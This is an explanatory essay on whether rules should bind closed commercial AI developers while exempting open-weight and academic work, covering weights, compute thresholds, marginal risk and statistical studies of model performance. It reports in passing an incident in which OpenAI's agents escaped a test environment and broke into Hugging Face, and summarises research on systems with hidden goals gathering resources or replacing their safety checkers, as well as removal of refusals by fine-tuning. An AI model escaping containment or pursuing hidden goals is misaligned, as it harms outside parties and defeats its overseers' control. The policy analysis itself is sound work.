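# Whether to restrict closed commercial AI development while leaving open and academic work free

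## Closed, open and academic AI, and what it means to restrict one of them

AI developers differ in how much of their work they give away. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, let anyone download theirs. Universities publish papers and code, and sometimes a small model. Some rules and proposals meant to reduce the dangers of AI bind only the companies that keep their models closed.

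The White House separated closed from open models in August 2026, when it settled how federal officials would review advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the voluntary review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its wording. Officials told the industry that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

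AFP, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, thought the exemption was probably meant to help the United States keep up with China. That strategic reason does not settle whether closed models are more dangerous. Some argue that they are not, because closed companies, open developers and universities all build on the same published methods, so a rule for closed companies alone singles out one group for what all of them do. Others reply that danger depends on scale, computing power and who has access to the model, and these replies do not all support the same rule.

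### What a developer can keep or publish

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm shows the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network gets one wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) without asking anyone.

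Besides the weights, a developer can release or withhold its methods, its code, its data and access to the running model. The methods are the design of the network and the training procedure, which researchers usually describe in a paper. The code implements these methods, and developers can publish the code for running a model without the code for training it, as Meta did with its Llama models. The data are the text, images or other examples from which the model learned. Access means using the model without having a copy of it, through a chat application or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers.

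The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, keeps its weights private, so other people can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's R1. An open-source model, such as OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data and code, so a laboratory with enough money could rebuild it from scratch. Academic work is research by universities and public institutes, usually published as a paper with some code.

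| Example | Built by | Weights | Training data and code | What others can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude | Companies | Kept | Kept | Use it on the company's terms |
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek R1 | Companies | Published | Usually kept | Download, run and alter it |
| OLMo | Non-profit institute | Published | Published | All of that, and retrain it from scratch |
| A typical university paper | Research group | Sometimes, for a small model | Often published, at least in part | Repeat the experiment and build on it |

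Journalists and companies use "open source" and "open-weight" loosely. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) uses both terms for the same Chinese models, the first in the headline and the second in the line below it. Specialists also disagree about what "open source" requires. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that critics still contest this. Depending on the definition, a legal exemption for "open-source AI" could apply to only a handful of research models or to nearly every model that anyone can download.

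For most questions of danger, the weights matter most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that reproducing a model requires its data and code, while repurposing it requires only the weights. Licences do little to prevent repurposing. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

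A closed model stays closed only if nobody steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the same access as the user of an open-weight model, but to a stronger model.

### Commercial and closed are separate properties

Companies, rather than volunteers or professors, develop the open models that matter most here. These include Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and the open-weight models of Mistral in France and of Meta and Nvidia in the United States. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), sharing data as well as weights is more typical of smaller models from universities and governments, such as the multilingual model BLOOM.

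Some companies release some models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 while keeping its flagship closed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which sorts models for statistical work, marks a family of models as "mixed" when only some of its releases are downloadable, and then looks for evidence about the particular release. A regulator would also have to classify each release separately, because the company behind it may have both open and closed models.

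Open weights also end up inside commercial products. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November, reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A rule that binds "closed commercial developers" must specify whether it covers a firm that downloads open weights, trains them further and sells the result as a service. An exemption for universities alone would leave out OLMo, which comes from neither a university nor a company.

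### Training compute and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers also use "compute" for the chips themselves and for their speed. For language models, a common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The network performs about two operations per weight to process each token, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few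 universities could pay. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and several statutes use it as a threshold. It captures less than it used to because, since the start of 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from refinement after pre-training and from extra computation while the model is answering. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and so acquire some of its abilities with a small fraction of the original compute.

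The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* refers to the most advanced systems "available", which is slightly narrower, since a company can use a model in-house before anyone outside sees it. Because the frontier moves, a rule about frontier models needs a threshold that moves with it, and officials have found it hard to set one. The executive order behind the White House review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency and a classified test of cyber capabilities. Axios' sources said that the review has no clear definition of "state of the art". "Frontier" also does not mean the same as "closed". The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months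 on most estimates, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier.

### Where a rule can take hold, and what it can demand

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it in-house or releases it, or when researchers publish the methods behind it. The stage at which the rule applies determines much of what an exemption for open models can mean.

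Every model is closed during training. The developer decides later whether to publish the weights and may change its mind, so a rule that restricts training but exempts open developers relies on their promise to publish. A rule that applies at release avoids this problem but doesn't cover anything that happens before then. Companies run new models internally to test them and to do their own work, and Bengio and colleagues list this internal use among the things outsiders know least about. Internal use can cause harm even if the model has no customers. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an experiment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

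A company with a closed model can open access gradually, watch how people use it, block some users and fix a fault for everyone at once. A company that publishes weights makes a single decision it can't fully reverse, because hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on other people's machines. A rule on open weights therefore has to come before release to have much effect, while regulators can still act on closed models afterwards.

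Restrictions on publishing methods would affect academic work the most, because academics routinely publish their methods. The White House review does not cover publication. If the danger lay in the shared methods, a regulator who wanted to reduce it would have to start by restricting their publication, and would soon be telling scientists which papers they may publish. Few people want this, even among those who want strict rules for companies.

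Rules on AI developers can impose duties or limits. Duties let a developer proceed once it has met requirements such as testing the model, reporting the results or letting auditors in. Limits, such as licences, pauses and bans, stop the developer or make it wait for permission. The June executive order contains voluntary duties rather than limits. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September also consists of voluntary duties. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these as internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee.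 CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* shows that the signatories include Meta and Nvidia, so the accord, unlike the review, does not sort companies by whether they publish their weights.

Some duties act as limits for open models. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor how people use its models and to cut off abusers. A closed company could comply, but a developer that publishes weights could not, because it cannot monitor the model after release. For that developer, the duty would amount to a ban. Tse and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted a general risk framework to open-weight models, since many of its measures assumed that the developer could still restrict access or withdraw the model. Some exemptions for open models may therefore exist only because the duty does not suit them, which is a stronger reason to write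 a different duty than to write none.

### Three kinds of harm

The case for treating closed and open models differently depends on the harm being considered. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The evidence on selective restrictions mostly concerns one kind of harm from each category: misuse by users, models that act outside their developer's control, and concentration of power.

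Misuse covers fraud, cyberattacks and, in the most serious cases, help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers guard against it by training models to refuse harmful requests and by running filters and monitoring around them. A user who holds the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the filters or monitoring. An open model is therefore less safe from misuse than an equally capable closed one. Anyone who wants to exempt open models on grounds of danger has to argue something else, for instance that they are less capable or that their marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can add up to a large risk.

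It is less obvious that publishing the weights worsens the risk of models acting outside their developer's control, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. That risk depends on how capable the model is, what tools it has and how closely people supervise it, and the closed companies are ahead on capability at least. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release aggravates it. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself and has an interest in that conclusion. The field also has very few such events to learn from, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

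Concentration of power is an argument against closed models. If a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Publishing a model's weights weakens that control, because any firm with servers can then offer the model. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American laboratories to publish more, argues that competition among such hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But downloading a model doesn't give users the chips or the money to train the next one, so open release spreads the use of AI more widely than the ability to build it. Open release can also create dependence. The Reuters story reports that China hawks in Washington fear American companies will come to rely on Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen.

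## The argument from shared methods and the replies to it

OpenAI, DeepSeek and a university laboratory all train neural networks in broadly the same way, and researchers developed much of that approach in published papers. One can argue from this that a rule for closed companies alone makes no sense:

1. Closed companies, open developers and universities all build AI with the same published methods.
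2. The danger of AI comes from those methods.
3. So closed commercial work is no more dangerous than open or academic work.
4. A rule should restrict one group and spare the others only if that group's work is more dangerous.
5. So a rule that restricts only closed commercial developers is unjustified.

A government could reject step 4. It might restrict only the closed companies because they are few enough to inspect, or spare open developers to keep up with China, which AFP thought was the White House's reason. Neither reason depends on closed work being more dangerous. But anyone who defends such a rule on grounds of danger has to reject step 3, and so has to find a fault in step 1 or step 2.

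### Similar claims about open models

Published work more often makes the reverse argument, that open models are no more dangerous than closed ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, disputes the belief, which it attributes to Hillary Clinton among others, that open models pose a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones. It argues that the two kinds suit different purposes and that the greater risk now comes from a government that favours one of them. (It wrongly names Claude as the attacker in the Hugging Face break-in, when the agents were OpenAI's, but this error weakens its factual account more than its argument.) AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, concedes more, accepting that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent and may be impossible to withdraw. It would still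 permit open release unless good evidence shows a risk that lesser measures cannot contain.

Both pieces defend open developers, whereas the shared-methods argument defends closed ones. They also make a different comparison. Cato compares models of equal power, while the shared-methods argument compares closed companies with everyone else, whatever each of them can build. Suppose a closed company has the world's most capable model. That model may be more dangerous than any open one because it can do more, and publishing its weights might make it more dangerous still. In that case, Cato's claim and the shared-methods claim are both false.

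Others hold that open release is more dangerous than closed development. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, call it conventional wisdom that widely distributed models threaten public safety, since anyone can get them, alter them and pass them on. They contrast this with Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's view that open models are safer because more people can look for faults. They partly agree with him. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and publish what they find, but without the training data they can seldom trace a fault to its cause. If open release is more dangerous, a rule that restricts closed companies and exempts open developers exempts the wrong group. That would be a good reason to reject the rule, but it contradicts the shared-methods argument, according to which open and closed work are equally dangerous.

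### What would follow if the argument were right

An inspector who learns that two factories use the same poisonous process knows to treat them alike, but not whether to close both or neither. The shared-methods argument similarly gives a legislator a reason to treat closed commercial AI development and open or academic work alike, but leaves at least three policies to choose from.

One option is to restrict nobody. This requires a further claim, either that AI is not dangerous enough to justify restrictions or that restrictions would do too much harm. AI Frontiers made the first claim in August 2025, when it asserted that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. Anyone who relies on that claim today has to show that it still holds for much stronger models.

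Another policy is to restrict everyone, which would cover a doctoral student's conference paper as well as OpenAI's next training run. This policy is unpopular, but steps 1 and 2 support it as much as they support leaving everyone alone.

A legislator could also restrict AI on a basis other than openness, such as its purpose or method. A rule might cover anyone who trains a model on data about dangerous viruses, whether in a company or a university. Training compute thresholds also ignore openness, but they conflict with a strict reading of step 2. If the danger came from the methods alone, two training runs with the same method would be equally dangerous even if one used a million times more compute. Few people would accept that, so step 2 is hard to defend, and step 1 has weaknesses too.

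### How public the methods are

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers had become reluctant to publish advances that gave them a commercial advantage or that others might misuse. New methods therefore spread increasingly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs.

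Publishing a model's weights is not the same as publishing the methods used to build it. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build its much better successor, Llama 3, because nobody can recover the training data from the weights, just as a cook cannot work out an exact recipe from the finished cake.

So step 1 is true of the general approach but less true of the details. This difference does not prove that closed work is more dangerous, but it means we cannot assume that closed and open work are equally dangerous. The difference may be small in practice, since open-weight developers are only months behind. The companies' secrets may get out, others may rediscover them, or they may matter less than the companies believe. Distillation could also explain the short lag, because it can pass on abilities without revealing how anyone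 produced them.

### Scale

The same method gives very different results with different amounts of compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that a language model trained with little compute struggles to produce a coherent sentence, while one trained with much more can power a chatbot. They add that GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, showed previously unknown abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding. A dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, may also appear only above some amount of compute. If so, a university that uses the same method with a thousandth of the chips will not get it. It takes statistical studies to estimate how much compute contributes compared with better methods and data.

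Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a developer can run at once. One copy running for an afternoon is enough to get instructions for a weapon, but attacking thousands of companies at the same time or replacing a research staff takes a data centre.

The argument from scale applies to whoever has the most compute, which at present mainly means the leading closed companies. It would apply equally to an open developer with the same budget. A legislator who finds it persuasive should therefore set a compute threshold for the restriction instead of basing it on openness. Nearly all universities would fall below the threshold, so they would not need an exemption.

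Biology is an exception. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They warn that other specialised models, such as ones that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, could help someone develop a biological weapon without needing much compute. A well-funded university group could afford to train such a model. A blanket exemption for academic work would therefore cover the kind of research where low compute is least reassuring.

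### Access

Two copies of the same weights, one on the developer's own servers and the other on a public website, are a counterexample to step 2. They come from the same methods and the same amount of compute, but the public copy is easier to misuse.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to the same properties. For example, users can run the models on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patients' data to another company, but someone misusing a model can also avoid the developer's monitoring. The co-authors include people from Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open release, but their critics would mostly agree with them about these basic properties.

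One skilled person can train the refusals out of a model and pass the altered copy to many unskilled people, as Tse and colleagues point out. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes a model's refusals. When the developer of an open model releases a fix, only users who choose to install it get it. Someone can also apply next year's training methods to weights that a company published this year, so a model that was safe to release may not stay safe.

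Access is a matter of degree, though. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expert staff, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of malicious use at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Other people can rent such a model from a hosting company, but the company at least knows which model each customer is running. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and cite research on safeguards that broke down when a provider let customers fine-tune its model. Controlled tests measure how easily people can get around the safeguards on both open and closed models.

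Access counts against open release, and this is the hardest point for supporters of an open exemption to answer. Because developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, Tse and colleagues want testing to be triggered at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.AI helped write the framework and would have to meet this stricter requirement itself, which makes the recommendation more credible than it would be from a closed competitor. Academic papers raise much less concern, because readers who learn a method from them still need the compute and data to build anything dangerous with it.

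### Secrecy

Governments and other outsiders cannot prepare for an ability they do not know exists. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to sell some of them. Most of the writers work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who supervise them. Their reasoning is mainly economic. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. It can also speed up work on its own successor. The leading company would then pull further ahead, and would have a reason not to show its rivals what it has.

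One danger they describe is that a system with hidden goals could gather resources unnoticed while doing research on later systems, or even replacing the people who check their safety. Without assuming such a scenario, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments have little view of how companies use AI internally, because most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders. After release, public scrutiny can also reveal problems and push the company to respond, but internal use brings no such scrutiny. The law may reach further than current practice, however. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and concluded that in most of them a broad reading of "deploy" could include internal use.

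Much of this is inferred from incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence of how well companies scrutinise their internal systems. The Hugging Face break-in, which began as an OpenAI experiment, shows that internal work can harm outsiders, but one incident is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Secrecy counts against closed companies and, to a lesser extent, against open developers, whose models are also secret until release. Once an open developer publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can examine them. But a government can remedy secrecy by requiring disclosure, without limiting development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on secure systems that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

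### Concentration of power

A company that alone controls a model chooses its customers and its price, and also decides how the model behaves for everyone who depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with open-weight models, whose behavior users can change. They add that when many applications rely on the same few models, one flaw can make all of them fail together. AI Frontiers uses the term "digital feudalism" for a future in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of firms. It cites 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Llama as evidence that people want to alter models for themselves.

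Stix and colleagues have a more extreme fear, that a company whose internal systems rapidly improved their own successors might gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before any government noticed. Nobody has observed this, and how seriously to take it depends on how fast AI can accelerate AI research.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the markets for chips and computing services to stay concentrated even with open release. An open developer can also keep some control through its licence. Nobel and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta gave permission.

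Concentration of power is a reason to restrict closed companies, and unlike scale, it justifies treating an open developer more gently than a closed one with the same amount of compute. So someone who would restrict only closed companies because of the danger has to believe that secrecy and concentration together are more dangerous than the extra misuse that open access allows. That comparison depends partly on how much each new model adds to what people can already do.

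### Marginal risk in both directions

Nobody can fairly blame a release for harm that would have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues base their procedure for estimating marginal risk on this idea. An analyst names a specific threat and the likely attackers, finds out how much harm the threat already causes and what defences exist, and estimates how much risk open models add. The analyst also assesses how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

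Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding weaknesses in software, partly because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without special skills make images of a specific victim. Both judgements date from February 2024. The judgement about software assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption should be checked before it is applied to 2026.

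The risk from a new closed model also depends on what people can already do with downloadable ones, so it matters which kind of developer releases an ability first. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of some serious attack is 1 per cent with existing tools. It rises to 1.5 per cent once a company offers a new AI ability through a monitored service, and to 3 per cent once anyone can download a model with that ability. If the closed company releases first, it adds half a percentage point and a later open release adds one and a half. If an open developer releases first, it adds two points and a later closed release adds nothing. An open model can therefore add risk even when a closed one already has the same abilities, and a closed model can add risk even though its provider monitors it. An academic paper adds almost no risk if it repeats a known method, but may add a good deal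 if it reveals a dangerous one for the first time.

Closed companies already use marginal risk to judge their own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, covers the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than that developer and to acknowledge the change publicly. Microsoft's framework compared its models with available open-weight ones. An open release with weak safeguards can therefore lead to weaker safeguards on closed models.

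Williams and colleagues doubt that such adjustments leave the total risk unchanged. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and an attacker may combine two models to do what neither could do alone. Companies also have difficulty judging how capable a competitor's model is or what safeguards it has. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

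The baseline also rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open-weight release only by comparison with the previous one, because total risk could then grow exponentially. If each release is allowed to add 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten releases could multiply it by 2.6 and twenty-five by almost eleven. No single step looks alarming, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

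One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of companies' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they used. A fixed baseline makes the accumulated risk visible, but using one also holds the latest developer responsible for risk that others created. Regulators therefore need to know the total risk to decide how strict the rules should be, and the added risk to judge what a particular restriction would achieve.

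Kapoor and colleagues leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over, and marginal reasoning gives stranger results for these. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a deliberately simple example. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89 per cent. With two developers it is 86 per cent, so the third seems to add little, but with only one it is still 72 per cent. On these invented numbers, a rule that stopped two developers and exempted the third would leave most of the risk.

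The post's author adds that the risks from different developers are correlated because they all use similar technology. If nobody knows whether that technology is safe, and one company's system turns out to be uncontrollable, the others' systems probably will too. Step 2 of the shared-methods argument may be nearly true for accidents of this kind. If so, it would support rules for every developer that builds such systems, with no special exemption for closed companies.

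### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

How quickly the baseline rises depends on how soon others can reproduce the leading developer's capabilities. Pilz and colleagues model this in two steps. Money spent on training, *i*, buys an amount of compute, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), that depends on the price of hardware. That compute produces a level of performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), that depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Together these give *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient over time, so the same money buys more performance each year.

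The improvement can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this accuracy every nine months.

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance, and those who keep spending the same amount reach a higher level than before. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Small developers can therefore catch up with what the leader could do last year, but the leader has meanwhile moved on to something new.

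The developer that spends the most generally reaches a dangerous capability first. At any given time, all developers get the same performance for the same money, so the one that spends the most gets the most performance. As methods and hardware improve, it reaches each new capability before the others, whether useful or dangerous. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that developers can miss a dangerous capability in testing and discover it only after many people have the model.

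The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra spending could barely improve them. Nobody knows whether dangerous abilities have such ceilings. If they do, smaller developers will eventually reach the same level, and safety will depend on whether the ability favours attackers or defenders.

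The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better methods and hardware, and that each can use only models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods to themselves, both of which widen the gap. Selling access to a model gives others some use of its abilities under the seller's control, while theft or publication of the weights gives them the abilities outright.

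An example with illustrative figures shows the time scales. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year, meaning that a given capability needs a third as much training compute each year. (In image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months, which is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year.) The leader has just used compute *C* to reach a dangerous capability. A rival company has a fifth as much compute, and both companies' compute grows fivefold a year.

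After *t* years the rival has 5ᵗ × *C*/5 of compute and needs only *C*/3ᵗ. It reaches the capability when 15ᵗ = 5, so *t* = ln 5 / ln 15, or about 0.59 years (seven months). By then the leader, which still has five times as much compute, has advanced past that capability. A university group with a fixed thousandth of *C* can rely only on better methods. It reaches the capability when 3ᵗ = 1,000, so *t* = ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years.

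Changing the assumption about who gets new methods, and when, gives the following delays:

| What reaches the others | Rival company | University group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New methods, at once | 7 months | 6.3 years |
| New methods, after one year | 12 months | 7.3 years |
| No new methods at all | 12 months | Never |
| The leader's weights | No delay | No delay |

After twelve months the rival has as much compute as the leader used and needs no newer methods, so two of its figures are the same. In this example, secrecy about methods delays a fast-growing company by at most five months, but it can shut out a university altogether. A ban on publishing new methods would most hinder the group least likely to build the dangerous model. Publishing the weights removes the delay for everyone, although users still need enough chips to run the model.

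The same figures give a rough idea of what a selective restriction could achieve. Suppose the next dangerous capability requires fifteen times as much compute with today's methods. The leader would reach it in a year, through fivefold growth in compute and threefold better methods, and the rival would reach it seven months later. If a rule stopped the leader but exempted the rival for publishing its weights, the capability would first appear in month 19 instead of month 12, and anyone could download it immediately.

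Even without the rule, the public would have received the capability in month 19. The rule removes the seven months in which only a closed company has it. Pilz and colleagues value that interval because governments and developers can use it to test the model, warn others and build defences. Someone who fears secrecy and concentrated power more than misuse might be glad to lose it. The actual delay could be longer than the example suggests, because followers learn from the leader's papers, products and outputs, and might progress more slowly with nobody to copy.

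## Statistical studies of what makes the strongest models strong

How far a rival or a university lags behind the leading developer depends on how much of a model's ability comes from compute rather than technique. If technique mattered far more, anyone who read the papers could build a model nearly as powerful, and the shared-methods argument would be hard to rebut. Researchers can estimate the two contributions by comparing many models that differ in training compute, release date and developer.

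*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether the leading companies have proprietary techniques that give them a lasting advantage or simply train with more compute. It measures ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and adjusts the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

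### How the regression separates compute from technique

An exam score cannot pass 100 per cent, so every tenfold increase in compute cannot keep adding the same number of percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score *y* into log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, a score of 73 per cent has log-odds of 1, and a score of 88 per cent has log-odds of 2. They then fit this equation to the 809 models:

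log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

| Term | What it stands for | Estimated size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Operations used in training, from the 6 × N × D rule | Ten times as much adds 0.79 log-odds |
| Period | Improvements that the whole field shared between one release window and another | From the first window to the last, worth 7.5 times as much compute |
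| Developer | What one company does consistently better, such as its data or engineering | Up to 61 times as much compute, relative to small developers |
| Remainder | Whatever is peculiar to one model | A factor of 41 between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles |

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, so its score rises to 69 per cent. A model that scores 90 per cent rises only to about 95.

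The same coefficient converts any other effect into an equivalent change in compute. Shared progress added 0.69 log-odds, as much as multiplying compute by 7.5 would add (0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 ≈ 0.69). This would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. By the study's figures, the compute used for the top model grew by a factor of about 5,000 over the same period. That adds about 2.9 log-odds (0.79 × 3.7) and would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 95 per cent.

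The shared progress was less steady than a single factor of 7.5 suggests. Nearly all of it had arrived by the second of the three release windows, which ended in June 2024. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the ten large companies they name, the gain fell to 0.31 log-odds, too little to distinguish from zero. Small developers may have been adopting techniques that the large ones already had. The shared-methods argument would predict roughly this, except that the small developers didn't catch up.

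### A third of the differences, or nearly all of them

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. To get the first figure, they added compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit (a Shapley decomposition). Company and period effects explained about a fifth of the variation, most of it due to the company, and the remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Many of the 809 are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, with almost the same training compute, so the differences between them must come from something other than compute.

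The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from splitting up the score of one leading model at a time. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first window, and 88 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These shares depend on which small amount of compute one counts from, and that choice is arbitrary because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if one counts from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 10²² FLOP would give about 52 and 81 per cent.

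Comparing one leading model with the next avoids this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent, a rise of 2.5 log-odds. The equation predicted a rise of 2.9 from the extra compute alone, more than the whole gain, plus 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from OpenAI's own techniques. GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 log-odds short of the equation's overall prediction.

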